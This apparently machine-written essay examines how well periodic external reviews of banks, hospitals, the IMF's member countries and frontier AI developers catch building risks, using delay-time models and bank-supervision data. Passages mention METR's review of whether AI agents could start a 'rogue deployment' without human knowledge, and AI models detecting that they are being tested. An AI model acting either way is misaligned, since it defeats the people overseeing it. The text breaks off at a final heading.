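# How well periodic external reviews detect building risks before they materialise

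## What a periodic external review is, and what counts as an early warning

A periodic external review is an examination of an institution by an outside body, repeated at intervals, with some published result. The reviewed party may be a country, a bank, a hospital, a factory or a company that builds AI. Reviews serve several purposes, including checking that people follow the rules, but a major reason for having them is that they are meant to detect building risks while someone can still act. Building risks are weaknesses that grow for some time before they cause visible harm.

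The International Monetary Fund (IMF) reviews its member countries through Article IV consultations. A staff team visits the country, usually once a year, assesses its policies and writes a report, which the Fund's Executive Board then discusses. *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011), by the Fund's own Independent Evaluation Office, describes the aim as heading off threats to international stability and alerting members to their vulnerabilities.

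American bank examinations are narrower and far more numerous. Federal or state examiners visit a typical bank every 12 or 18 months and rate it from 1 (sound in every respect) to 5 (failure highly probable). The rating, called CAMELS, covers capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. It is confidential, and the public sees only the enforcement orders and corrected accounts that sometimes follow. *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) uses the confidential records of more than 200,000 examinations between 2000 and 2023, so banking is one of the few fields where researchers can measure detection.

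The newest example concerns frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. In February and March 2026 METR, a Berkeley nonprofit, examined whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored those models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the exercise as a pilot, designed to be repeated and to cover whole companies rather than single product releases. METR had only tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026, so its periodic schedule was still mostly an intention.

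### From the calendar to the response

Article IV consultations follow a fixed schedule. This suits weaknesses that grow slowly, but a risk that appears the week after the team leaves can grow for most of a year before outsiders look again. In some fields that is far too long. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an accurate conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks.

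The team then gathers evidence by meeting officials and, according to the IMF, typically also parliamentarians, business representatives, labour unions and civil society groups. It can assess only what these people show it and what it thinks to ask for. If a country's largest bank is hiding losses from its own supervisor, the team will probably not hear of them either.

Judgement and verdict come next, and they are easy to confuse. Judgement is deciding what the evidence means. Two economists can look at the same surge in mortgage lending and disagree about whether it is a healthy market or a bubble. The verdict is what the team commits to in writing, especially in the summary. A sound worry in paragraph 40 is likely to be missed if the summary is cheerful. Many officials interviewed by the evaluation office after the 2008 crisis admitted that they had time to read only the executive summaries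 of the Fund's two flagship publications.

The report goes to the IMF's Board, the Board's views go to the country's government, and the IMF publishes most reports. Some warnings are never written down. In an annex to the evaluation, *How Did Country Authorities View the IMF's Performance?*, officials recalled that staff sometimes delivered sensitive messages privately and orally, and a few admitted they no longer remembered the content. Much more can be lost when the reviewed party has a say over publication. Anthropic used its right to redact METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) to remove a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, although METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk.

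Finally, the government either changes course or doesn't. Small losses at each stage compound. If each of the six stages (scheduling, evidence, judgement, verdict, publication, response) let through 90% of the warnings that reached it, only 53% would get through all six.

### Specific and general warnings

A warning can be general, such as "Risks to financial stability are rising", or specific, such as "This bank's property loans will wipe out its capital within two years if prices fall by a fifth". The second identifies the weakness, where it is and roughly when it could cause harm. Readers can act on a specific warning. It can also turn out to be wrong, whereas a general warning almost never does, because some risk is usually rising.

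Officials who had received IMF reports before 2008 complained of a "laundry list of warnings, with no prioritization", and asked how anyone should respond to a list with no probabilities and no sense of urgency. The evaluators judged the IMF on whether it had identified the weaknesses that made the financial system fragile, not on whether it had predicted the crisis or its timing. That seems the right standard, since an engineer can find a crack in a dam without knowing when the dam will burst. But it makes reviews hard to score, because a long enough list of weaknesses will include the one that mattered.

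A warning also has to concern the same outcome that someone later counts. METR (2026) reviewed part of a risk report in which Anthropic argued that one of its models, Claude Opus 4.6, posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research. METR judged the report's evidence inadequate but agreed with its conclusion because of other evidence. METR was therefore warning about the quality of Anthropic's argument, not about a catastrophe.

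### Measuring detection

Four quantities describe how well reviews detect building risks:

- The **detection rate** is the share of real building risks that reviewers flag before harm occurs.
- The **false alarm rate** is the share of sound institutions that reviewers wrongly flag.
- **Lead time** runs from the published warning to the harm.
- The **warning window** runs from the moment a weakness could first be found to the moment it causes harm.

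Suppose a competent examiner could find a lender's bad loans from January 2020, the examiners publish a warning in January 2022, and the lender collapses in January 2023. The warning window is three years and the lead time is one year. Better or more frequent reviews could have added at most two years of lead time. In practice, nobody directly observes when the window opens, because that date depends on how much access and skill one assumes the examiner has.

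A detection rate should also be stated with the period before failure that it covers. In the bank data, ratings of 1 or 2, the grades for healthy banks, made up only 7% of the ratings that failing banks held in their last year, but 52% of those they held over their last five years. Some of those good ratings were misses, but others may have been correct, because a typical failing bank's losses build up gradually over those five years and there may have been little to find at the start.

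When few institutions fail, most warnings can be false even if reviewers catch most of the failures. Suppose 20 of 1,000 institutions are heading for failure, and reviewers flag 70% of those 20 and 10% of the 980 sound ones. They raise 14 correct flags and 98 false ones, so only one flag in eight is correct. This happens because sound institutions outnumber failing ones by 49 to 1, so even a modest error rate among them produces many false flags. People who overlook this may be tempted to dismiss the reviewers when seven out of eight warnings prove false.

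The flags are still informative. Before the review, each institution had a 2% chance of being one of the 20 that failed. That chance rises to 12.5% for a flagged institution and falls to 0.7% for an unflagged one (6 of the remaining 888), so a flagged institution is about 18 times as likely to fail. Whether this is good enough depends on what people do with a flag. If they take a second, closer look, examining 112 institutions costs much less than examining all 1,000. This is worthwhile if preventing a failure is worth more than eight times the cost of one second look, assuming that the look finds the fault and someone then fixes it. If they close the institution or frighten its depositors into a run, 98 false alarms are unacceptable.

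Bank supervisors mostly respond first by examining a bank sooner and for longer. An average examination starts 415 days after the previous one and lasts 31 days. In a bank's last year before failure, the gap is 177 days and the examination lasts 51 days. Most banks with the worst rating, a 5, do not fail within three years. Their chance of failing in that time is 30%, more than 80 times that of banks rated 1.

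Reviewers can also change the threshold for issuing a warning. Depending on the threshold, bank ratings used to forecast failures one year ahead catch about 75% of failures with a false alarm rate under 1%, or close to 90% with a rate of around 5%. The table applies those results to the same 1,000 institutions, with the false alarm rates rounded to 1% and 5%.

| Detection rate and false alarm rate | Failing institutions flagged | Sound institutions flagged | Share of flags that are right |
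|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example: 70% and 10% | 14 of 20 | 98 of 980 | 12.5% |
| Bank ratings, high bar: 75% and 1% | 15 of 20 | 10 of 980 | 60% |
| Bank ratings, low bar: 90% and 5% | 18 of 20 | 49 of 980 | 27% |

Lowering the threshold catches three more failures but produces 39 more false alarms. Well under 2% of real banks fail each year, so in practice the last column would be lower in every row.

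### Why the record is hard to score

Measuring early detection requires someone to look back and count which warnings were right, and hindsight makes this difficult. Once people know an outcome, they tend to think it was likely all along, and vague earlier remarks start to look like warnings. *Complexity in simulation-based education* cites a review that found more than 800 published articles on this effect. In an experiment reported in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants put the probability of the actual outcome at 60.7% on average under hindsight instructions and 49.5% under foresight instructions. Instructions seem to reduce this moderate gap, since the estimates of participants who began with hindsight instructions fell from 58.9% to 49.2% when the instructions changed.

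In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants rated outcomes as less foreseeable and less inevitable after learning them, which is the reverse of the usual result. But their memory of their own earlier expectations did shift towards what had happened. This is a reason to trust dated documents over interviews when scoring reviews, since an official who sincerely remembers having worried may not have worried at the time. Long documents can also be a problem. *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias* suggests that more information may feed hindsight bias, because readers who know about a bad outcome look for signs of it. Such signs are easy to find in a country report with a paragraph on every conceivable risk.

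A second difficulty is that acting on a warning can prevent the event that would have confirmed it. Suppose that 10 of the 14 correctly flagged institutions in the earlier example of 1,000 fix their problems. Ten failures then occur, four with a flag and six without. The measured detection rate falls from 70% to 40%, and only 4 of the 112 flags appear correct, even though the warnings prevented ten failures. If the institutions had ignored the warnings, the measured rate would have stayed at 70%.

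Warnings can also help cause the events they predict. Officials told the IMF's evaluators that the Fund walks a very fine line between pointing out the risk of a crisis and setting one off. In banking the link is more direct, because a bank usually fails when its supervisors decide to close it, and this partly explains the one-year figures above. Correia and colleagues measured the effect using banks that alternate between federal examiners and more lenient state ones. The rotation made it roughly random which of these banks had a federal examination early in the 2008 crisis. Stricter supervision raised a bank's chance of failing during the crisis by 3.2 percentage points, compared with an average failure rate of 3.4%.

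Counting confirmed weaknesses instead of collapses partly avoids both problems. In quarters just after an examination, banks within a year of failure had a 30% chance of revising their reported equity downwards and a 2% chance of revising it upwards. The downward revisions show that overstated accounts came to light, whatever happened to the bank afterwards.

Accident inquiries also distort the record, because they study only failures. In the worked example, investigators would review the 20 institutions that collapsed, find a flag in 14 of them, and conclude that warnings were ignored. They would not review the 98 institutions that had the same flag but did not collapse. The bank data show how misleading this can be. Federal agencies had taken public enforcement action against more than 80% of the banks that later failed, but also against 35% of the banks that survived. With about 550 failures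 among some 10,000 banks, roughly one in every eight or nine banks that faced such action failed, which is close to the ratio in the worked example.

The same habit can make reviewers look worse than they are. A single famous miss is very little evidence of how often reviewers detect problems, but critics took the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 as evidence that supervisors do not see failures coming, because the bank had been rated 2, "satisfactory", beforehand.

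### What a fair test needs

In a fair test, coders read old reviews without knowing what happened next, and they decide beforehand what counts as a flag and over what horizon. Medical researchers have learned to worry about hindsight. *The HEART score in predicting major adverse cardiac events* deals with a points system for patients with chest pain that includes a doctor's impression of the patient's history. An assessor working from old records who knows the patient later had a cardiac event may mark that history as "highly suspicious", which makes the score look more predictive than it is. Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias*, used a design that others could borrow, giving groups of doctors the same case with one of three endings (a suicide, a homicide or no incident). Blinding is harder with countries, because few economists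 could read a 2007 report on Iceland and forget what came next. Coders would need the names and dates removed, and even then some would guess the country.

The sample has to include companies that did not fail, because the false alarm rate can't be calculated without them. It also has to be large enough to contain a fair number of failures. Banking meets that second condition, but AI does not yet, because a detection rate can't be calculated from a single joint review of four companies.

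Finally, reviewers should have to predict better than a simple statistical forecast, not just better than chance, which is often easy. In an earlier paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Failing Banks* (2024), the same three economists studied American banks from 1865 to 2023 and found that failures were highly predictable from simple figures in public accounts. Examiners seem to add something to those figures. Columbia SIPA's *Supervision Matters* (2026), a set of conference slides, summarises research finding that ratings partly reflect public data but also contain non-public insight, and contain more of it when examiners work on site.

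To compare the two, Correia and colleagues built a forecast from a bank's income, its reliance on time deposits (a relatively expensive form of funding) and the growth of its lending. As one check, they re-estimated the forecast repeatedly, using only the data available up to each date. They scored forecasts by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen failing bank ranks as riskier than a randomly chosen survivor; random guessing scores 50%. The examiners' ratings scored 96% one year ahead, and at that range they tended to predict failure better than the public accounts did. At longer horizons, where a warning would leave more time to act, simple measures from public accounts did better than the ratings, perhaps because a rating mainly describes a bank's present condition.

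## How often a review must be repeated

If a review mainly describes an institution's condition at the time of the visit, its value depends on how soon the reviewers come back. Maintenance engineers face the same question when they decide how often to stop a machine and inspect it. One of their main tools is the delay-time model, which began with work on buildings in 1976. *Delay Time Models of Industrial Inspection Maintenance Problems* (Christer and Waller, 1984) extended it to factories. Engineers now use such models very often, according to *Condition based maintenance policies under imperfect maintenance at scheduled and unscheduled opportunities* (2019).

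The model divides the life of a weakness into two stages. At first there is nothing to find. The second stage begins when a defect appears that an inspector could notice, and ends when the machine fails. Engineers call the length of this second stage the delay time, which is the same as the warning window.

The window for detecting a defect depends on who is looking as well as on the defect. Wang's *Delay Time Modelling* gives the example of a car exhaust that collapses because its support bracket has rusted through. The driver gets almost no warning, because drivers don't normally look under their cars, but a mechanic could have seen the rust weeks or months earlier. Similarly, a bank's bad loans may be obvious in its loan files long before they show up in its published accounts.

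### What a fixed schedule misses

In the simplest version of the model, weaknesses arise at random times, and reviewers come every T months and find every weakness present. Warning windows follow an exponential distribution with a mean of m months, so a weakness is equally likely to cause harm in the coming month whether it is a week or a year old. Under this distribution, 63% of windows are shorter than the mean.

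Reviewers catch a weakness that arises s months before the next review only if its window lasts longer than s months, which has probability e^(−s/m). Since the weakness can arise at any point between two reviews, s is equally likely to take any value from 0 to T. Averaging e^(−s/m) over this range gives the share caught, (m/T)(1 − e^(−T/m)). The share missed is therefore 1 − (m/T)(1 − e^(−T/m)).

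If the average window is six months, yearly reviews miss about 57% of weaknesses and quarterly reviews miss about 21%. Quarterly reviews still miss some because many windows open and close within three months.

The share of risks missed depends only on the ratio of T, the time between reviews, to m, the average window for detecting a risk. Yearly reviews would miss 21% of risks if the average window were two years, but 92% if it were one month. A yearly schedule may therefore suit banks, whose losses often build up over several years, but be nearly useless for an AI system whose weaknesses cause harm within weeks.

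If the review interval equals the average window and windows are exponentially distributed, reviews miss 37% of risks. Half-yearly reviews would catch every risk if every window lasted exactly six months. Wang notes that the potential-failure interval, a similar and well-known concept in reliability engineering, treats the window as constant, so engineers who rely on it can overestimate what their schedule will catch.

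Reviewers also overlook weaknesses. Wang found that delay-time case studies did not support the assumption of perfect inspections. Suppose each review has probability r of finding a weakness that is present. If reviewers overlook it, they get another chance only if it stays harmless for T more months. Over successive reviews, the share of weaknesses caught is the share that perfect reviews would catch multiplied by r / (1 − (1 − r)e^(−T/m)). When r is one half, yearly reviews miss about 77% of weaknesses and quarterly reviews miss about 44%.

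Slow publication further reduces the share of weaknesses reported before they cause harm. If reviewers publish L months after finding a weakness, their warning arrives in time only if the weakness stays harmless for those L months, which has probability e^(−L/m). With an average window of six months, a two-month lag cuts the share caught in time by about 28%. Quarterly reviews with this lag miss as many weaknesses as quarterly reviews that detect only half the weaknesses present but whose findings are published immediately.

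The table gives the share of weaknesses missed under several schedules, assuming an average window of six months. In the "blind to half" column, reviewers always find half of the weaknesses and never find the other half.

| Interval between reviews | Perfect reviews | Perfect, published two months late | Each review finds half | Blind to half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 57% | 69% | 77% | 78% |
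| 6 months | 37% | 55% | 61% | 68% |
| 3 months | 21% | 44% | 44% | 61% |
| 1 month | 8% | 34% | 20% | 54% |

The last two columns differ because the "each review finds half" figures give every later review the same 50% chance of finding what an earlier one overlooked. This is optimistic, because a team that keeps using the same method tends to miss the same thing twice. Whatever hid the weakness the first time, such as a missing document or a mistaken theory of what matters, is probably still there. The other column assumes that reviewers have a permanent blind spot. A single review finds half of the weaknesses present under both assumptions, and yearly reviews give nearly the same result. With monthly reviews, the share missed is 20% if each review finds half and 54% if the blind spot is permanent. More frequent reviews therefore help much less when the blind spot is permanent, and no schedule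 can bring the share missed below 50%.

Frequent reviews also take more time. Wang works through an example of a factory where two defects arise each day, inspectors find 70% of the defects present, and each inspection or breakdown stops work for half an hour. Weekly inspections minimise the total time lost. More frequent ones would prevent more breakdowns but take more time than they saved. The best interval for reviewing a bank or an AI developer depends on a similar comparison, although the harm is much harder to quantify than lost production time.

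### Slow problems are easier to catch

Cancer screening uses almost the same mathematics. There, the warning window is called the sojourn time, when a tumour is detectable but causes no symptoms. Dekker and Scarf made this comparison in a survey of maintenance models. Duffy, Hudson and colleagues (2022), in *Recovery of the breast screening programme following pandemic-related delays*, used exponential sojourn times, and their formula corrects for missed tumours in the same way that the formula above corrects for missed risks.

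Periodic checks are more likely to catch slow-growing problems because those problems are present for longer, an effect called length bias. *The screening mammography paradox* compares it to taking a crisp from a newly opened bag, since the one you pick is more likely to be big. Duffy and colleagues modelled slow and fast tumours, which screening could detect for an average of five years and two and a half years respectively before symptoms appeared. With screening every three years and 70% of invited women attending, their figures imply that screening finds 64% of the slow cancers among women who attend but only 46% of the fast ones.

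Length bias can mislead reviewers about their own performance. If equal numbers of fast and slow weaknesses arise in an institution, with average windows of 2 months and 24 months, perfect yearly reviews catch 17% of the fast ones and 79% of the slow ones. Slow weaknesses therefore make up 83% of those the reviewers find. The weaknesses they find would have taken another 20 months on average to cause harm, which makes yearly reviews seem more frequent than necessary. But the average window for all weaknesses is only 13 months, and four out of five of the weaknesses they miss are fast.

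The bias is strongest in a first review, which finds a backlog of old weaknesses. In this example, the first review of a long-established institution would find 12 slow weaknesses for every fast one. Later reviews would find about five if held yearly, or about two if held quarterly. Screening theory predicts the same decline. According to *Histopathologic indicators of breast cancer biology*, length bias may almost disappear by the third round if the screening interval is short. The bias seemed to persist in the paper's patients, possibly because the interval was too long to catch the fastest tumours, or because most of the later cancers came from the second round.

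*Age-specific differences in tumour characteristics between screen-detected and non-screen-detected breast cancers*, a study of Swedish women diagnosed between 2008 and 2017, found that screening more often detected tumours with a better prognosis, even after adjusting for their size and spread. Length bias could explain this. Tumours may also become more dangerous as they grow, so that those found early look milder. Reviewers face the same ambiguity when the problems they find are less serious than the ones they miss.

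At the extremes, some tumours cause symptoms without ever being visible on a mammogram, and others grow so slowly that they would never have killed the patient. Similarly, a reviewer who flags a real institutional risk that was growing too slowly to cause harm has not prevented any.

Duffy and colleagues also give a reason not to focus on frequency alone. During the recovery from the pandemic, London's screening services let women book their own appointments instead of sending them a fixed time. This used slots more efficiently, which allowed more frequent invitations, but only 46% of women attended, compared with 62% before. The model predicted that inviting women every three years with 46% attending would detect 222 cancers per 10,000 women invited over the screening ages, compared with 295 if they were invited every four years and 62% attended. A review team with a fixed number of staff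 faces a similar choice, and may find more risks by examining more of an institution at each review than by reviewing it more often.

### How quickly bank ratings go stale

Until the early 1970s, American supervisors examined every bank about once a year, according to the FDIC, the agency that insures bank deposits. They then began to rely more on analysing banks' accounts from a distance. By the late 1980s many banks had gone several years without an examination, even though banks were failing at a high rate. These gaps, though bad for supervision, gave researchers ratings of very different ages to compare.

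Cole and Gunther (1995), in *A CAMEL Rating's Shelf Life*, took the latest ratings of 9,880 banks at the end of 1987, 244 of which failed between April 1988 and March 1990. They compared the ratings with a statistical forecast that used seven figures from public accounts, such as capital, overdue loans and income. They had fitted the forecast only to earlier failures. For each method, they flagged the worst 10% of banks and counted how many of the failures were in that group.

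| Date of the accounts behind the rating | Banks | Failures caught by ratings | Failures caught by public accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last quarter of 1987 | 2,254 | 89% | 87% |
| Last two quarters | 4,529 | 88% | 87% |
| Last three quarters | 6,358 | 78% | 85% |
| All of 1987 | 7,872 | 73% | 86% |
| Any date | 9,880 | 74% | 88% |
| 1986 or earlier only | 2,008 | 59% | 95% |

Ratings were slightly better than public accounts at predicting bank failures when the ratings were no more than two quarters old. When ratings three quarters old were included, the accounts did better. Among banks last rated in 1986 or earlier, the ratings identified 59% of failures and the accounts identified 95%.

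Supervisors had tried to concentrate on the banks that worried them, so the banks in the last row were not a random sample. Old ratings may have belonged disproportionately to banks that had once looked safe. But nearly all the failures among them could be identified from public accounts, so the problem was that the ratings were out of date, rather than that these failures were especially hard to foresee.

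Fresh ratings barely beat the accounts, which is more surprising because examiners had read the same accounts and seen the loan files as well. Cole and Gunther explain that examiners make banks recognise losses, which then appear in the accounts and improve forecasts based on them. In support of this, Correia and colleagues more recently found that the chance of a bank revising its past accounts jumps in the month of an examination and returns to its usual level about six months later. Comparing ratings with accounts therefore understates what examinations contribute.

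Hirtle and Lopez (1999), in *Supervisory Information and the Frequency of Bank Examinations*, asked how long the private information from an examination remains useful. Using more than 49,000 full examinations from 1989 to 1995, they tried to predict the rating each bank would receive. One forecast used the bank's accounts and a few other known facts, and the other added the bank's previous rating. They fitted both forecasts to one year's examinations and tested them on the next year's. As long as the second forecast was more accurate, the previous examination must still have contained useful information that the accounts did not.

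A bank's previous rating stopped improving forecasts after 6 to 12 quarters (one and a half to three years). For banks that already had a poor rating of 3, 4 or 5, it stopped after only three to six quarters. Ratings also became outdated faster early in the period, when the industry was in trouble. In the 1990 test, when the previous rating was up to six quarters old, the forecast that included it was right about 75% of the time, and the forecast without it was right 67% of the time. When the rating was older, both forecasts were right only about 40% of the time. Ratings more than three years old mostly made the forecasts worse.

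The estimates of half a year and three years measure different things. Cole and Gunther's half a year is how long it takes for a rating to become a worse guide than public accounts. Hirtle and Lopez's three years is how long it takes for a rating to stop adding anything to those accounts. They call their figure an upper bound on the sensible interval, since supervisors should return while the old information still has some value, and they judged yearly examinations reasonable, particularly in hard times. Both results suggest that a schedule is most likely to be too slow for troubled institutions and during crises, when warnings matter most.

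Much of a repeat examination's result is predictable. *Bank Supervision as Information Production* (Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) studied the ratings of American bank holding companies from 2005 to 2023 and found that previous ratings, financial figures and market data explained 70–80% of the variation. The rest includes private insight that examiners gain on site, but presumably also error and temperament. Still, a review that uses only information already available to outsiders is unlikely to add much, however often reviewers repeat it.

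### Whether more frequent examinations reduce harm

Supervisors examine weak banks more often, so simply comparing banks examined often with banks examined rarely would be misleading. Rezende and Wu (2013), in *The Effects of Supervision on Bank Performance*, avoided this problem by using a rule in American law. Supervisors must examine banks at least every 12 months, but can wait 18 months if a bank is sound and its assets are below a threshold. Two similar banks on either side of the threshold can therefore have different schedules. The threshold also rose over time, from $100 million to $250 million and then $500 million, which let Rezende and Wu separate the effect of examinations from other effects of a bank's size.

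Between 1994 and 2012, shortening the interval between reviews by 100 days reduced the share of loans that borrowers were failing to repay by 0.64 percentage points. The average share was only about 1%, so the effect is very large, perhaps suspiciously so. The share of loans written off fell by 0.09 points, compared with an average of about 0.4%, and return on equity rose by 1.68 points, compared with an average of about 12%.

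These results come from small banks. Emmons (2012), in *Discussion of "The Effects of Supervision on Bank Performance"*, objected that they provide no general evidence about large American banks or about other countries. American regulators have since made more banks eligible for less frequent examinations, raising the asset limit for sound banks on the 18-month cycle from $1 billion to $3 billion in 2018, according to the trade publication ABA Banking Journal (2018). The agencies said that this should not appreciably increase the risk of failure at small banks with relatively simple risks, but Rezende and Wu's results give some reason to doubt that.

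In 1983, office politics led the regional body that supervised savings and loan associations (lenders that mainly financed homes) in Texas and four neighbouring states to move its headquarters from Little Rock to Dallas. Most of its supervisors resigned, and only 11 employees of the supervision division moved, nine of them clerical or administrative. *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2017) compared lenders in these states with lenders elsewhere that followed the same regulations. Lenders in the affected states increased their risky property investments by up to 5 percentage points of their assets relative to the others. More of them failed, and their failures cost more.

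Commercial banks in the same states, which had different supervisors, showed no such pattern, so the regional economy is unlikely to be the cause. In 1986 the national board sent 250 staff to examine lenders in the region. In six weeks they carried out more than three times as many examinations as were done there in all of 1985, according to Bank Director's *When All the Examiners Left*. For many lenders it was the first comprehensive examination in two or three years. The additional risk-taking then stopped. The published version, *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021), also found that the shortage of supervisors led to longer delays in closing insolvent lenders.

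The region lost experienced people as well as examinations, so this was not a clean test of frequency. Still, lenders in Texas and its neighbours created more weaknesses when they expected nobody to look, whereas the delay-time model assumes that weaknesses arise at the same rate however often reviewers come. Where institutions can respond to reviewers in this way, the share of weaknesses caught understates the value of frequent reviews, because those reviews also prevent some weaknesses from arising.

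### Alternatives to a fixed interval

A simple improvement is to let each review set the date of the next. *A dependent complex degrading system with non-periodic inspection times* (2024) describes a maintenance policy in which engineers record how many defects a machine has and how far each has progressed, then use this to choose the next inspection date. Bank supervisors do something similar. In the 1990s they generally examined banks rated 4 or 5 twice a year, and Hirtle and Lopez's finding that information about troubled banks decays faster supports the practice. But this only helps with weaknesses that reviewers have already noticed, and if they wrongly judge an institution healthy, they will wait longer before the next review.

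Reviews triggered by events deal with part of that problem. Supervisors can bring an examination forward when a bank's accounts deteriorate, or visit outside the normal schedule. Such visits make up about 5% of all bank examinations and 14% of those in a bank's last year before failure. They are disruptive because supervisors usually plan examinations several months ahead and must move staff from other banks. They also require a trigger visible from outside the bank, such as a sudden expansion into property lending, so a fraud designed to leave the accounts unchanged would not prompt one.

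Continuous data can supply those triggers. Most central banks collect and analyse banks' financial information between visits, a practice known as off-site surveillance. For example, supervisors could update Cole and Gunther's forecast for every bank each quarter, although checked accounts generally arrived 45 to 70 days after the quarter ended. Degryse, Huylebroek and Van Doornik (2025) studied a more modern system at Brazil's central bank. After the system flagged a bank, the bank revealed inconsistencies in its risk reporting and lent less to its riskier borrowers. *The Value of Regulators as Monitors* found that when supervisors cut back their surveillance, banks lost more value if their cash flows were harder for outsiders to understand.

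Monitoring banks from a distance still depends on visits, because banks write their own accounts and examiners check them. In the revised version of their paper, Correia and colleagues conclude that supervision partly produces the hard information about equity that supervisors use to decide on closures. If supervisors stopped examining banks and relied on the forecast, it would probably become less accurate.

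A statistical forecast must also be based on past failures. Cole and Gunther estimate that it needs 50 to 100, more than American banking had in most years between the mid-1930s and the early 1980s. In a field with almost no recorded failures, such as frontier AI, people can collect continuous data but cannot yet use this method to set an alarm threshold, so they must judge for themselves which readings should trigger a visit.

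The remaining option is to station examiners inside the institution permanently. American banks with at least $10 billion in assets can face continuous examination instead of a yearly visit. There is less direct evidence on the effects of continuous examination than on examination intervals, and the evidence on intervals comes mostly from small banks. Kandrac and Schlusche cite research that offers some indirect support. It used the opening and closing of supervisors' field offices, and found that banks further from their supervisor had more debt and were more likely to fail.

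In the delay-time model, a permanent examiner reduces the interval between reviews almost to zero. This removes the misses that come from bad timing, including most of the fast-developing weaknesses that yearly reviewers never see. It doesn't help with weaknesses that the examiner's methods can't detect. Silicon Valley Bank, which was well above the $10 billion line, still had a satisfactory rating shortly before it collapsed. In Wang's example, a driver who is in the car every day never sees the rusting bracket, because only the mechanic, who comes rarely, looks underneath. An institution with resident examiners, or an AI developer with embedded reviewers, therefore still needs occasional visits from people who use different methods.

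## What reviewers are shown: preparation, sampling and paperwork

Reviewers with different methods help only if they get to see something new. Reviewers learn about an institution from its documents, interviews with its people, samples of its work and tests they run themselves. Any of these can mislead them, even when everyone involved is honest.

A document records what someone chose to write down, usually for a purpose other than the review. A signed training form, for example, is only limited evidence that anyone learned where the fire exit is. Similarly, medical notes do not always show meaningful differences in how well doctors perform, according to *Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback* (Schwartz, Peskin and colleagues, 2020).

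Interview findings depend on whom the reviewers meet. Institutions often suggest the interviewees, and they reasonably offer senior people who can explain the policy but may not have worked a night shift for years. People who do work nights may have stopped noticing that an alarm is broken, so reviewers who don't ask about alarms probably won't hear about it.

A sample can miss a problem by chance. Suppose 2% of a bank's loan files contain a serious problem. A random sample of 50 files has a 36% chance of including none of them, and reviewers would have to read 149 files to bring that chance below 5%. A miss is much more likely if the problem files are clustered. If they are all in one of the bank's 40 branches and the team visits five branches at random, it has only a 12.5% chance of visiting that branch, however many files it reads at each one.

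Direct tests are often the most convincing evidence, but their results apply only to the conditions tested. If everyone knows the fire drill is at eleven on Tuesday, a quick evacuation is weak evidence of how quickly people would get out at six in the evening with the lights out.

### How people behave while reviewers are present

The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, sends surveyors without warning every 18 to 36 months, and they stay for about a week. Losing accreditation can damage a hospital's reputation or even close it. AcademyHealth notes that staff know when a survey is under way, and hospitals often train them in "survey readiness".

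Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017), in *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals*, asked whether patients do better while surveyors are present. They studied admissions at 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012 under Medicare, the public insurance scheme that mainly covers older Americans. They compared about 245,000 patients admitted during survey weeks with about 1.46 million admitted in the three weeks before and after. The two groups had similar characteristics, reasons for admission and procedures. Because the hospitals did not choose the survey week, the comparison is fairly close to an experiment.

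Of the patients admitted in survey weeks, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% in other weeks. After adjustment for differences between patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.22). That would mean about 290 fewer deaths among survey-week patients, with an interval of about 25 to 540. To test whether chance could explain the gap, the researchers randomly shuffled the survey dates 1,000 times and recalculated it each time. The actual fall in deaths was larger than 99.5% of the shuffled ones. The difference was greater in major teaching hospitals, where the death rate was 5.93% in survey weeks and 6.41% in other weeks.

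So staff probably did something differently that made a difference, though nobody knows exactly what. Length of stay, infections with the bacterium *C. difficile* and the other safety measures in the study did not change significantly. Harvard Medical School's *Under Scrutiny* reports that the researchers think closer attention by clinicians under observation may explain the effect, which faded soon after the visits ended.

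Reviewers therefore see a slightly better hospital than the one patients use for the rest of the year, even if nobody is hiding anything. The relative fall in deaths was under 2% across all hospitals, so judging a hospital by its death rate would hardly mislead them. But deaths depend largely on how ill the patients are, so a small change in deaths could come from a large change in how carefully staff check drug doses. The distortion is presumably greatest for things staff can change quickly, such as a blocked corridor, and smaller for things they can't, such as a building's wiring. Evaluators of AI face a similar problem when a model detects that it is being tested.

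### Announced and unannounced visits

All of this happened during unannounced visits, where staff know they are being reviewed once the surveyors arrive. Advance notice also lets managers prepare beforehand. The Joint Commission moved to unannounced visits in 2006 on the premise that this was the "right thing to do", according to *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals' Patient Safety*, the protocol for an Australian study.

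Denmark's hospital accreditation institute ran a trial of unannounced surveys. According to the protocol, Ehlers and colleagues found that these were no better than announced ones at detecting quality problems in hospitals. They did not examine whether the prospect of a surprise visit improved safety culture between surveys, which is arguably the main reason for such visits. Australia tried short-notice assessments (with 48 hours' notice, for example) in 2017, then made them compulsory for all public and private hospitals.

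One possible explanation for the Danish result is that surveyors mostly look at policies, training records and committee minutes, which take months to produce, so a few weeks' warning makes little difference. Danish hospitals may also have had little to hide. Either explanation would limit how far the result applies elsewhere. In a factory where the main hazard is a locked door, a day's notice is enough to remove all sign of it. There is little other evidence to go on, as Due, Thorsen and Kousgaard (2021) point out in *The survey visit as a key evaluative event in accreditation* that research on the visit as a way of assessing compliance is scarce.

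### Audits that fail silently

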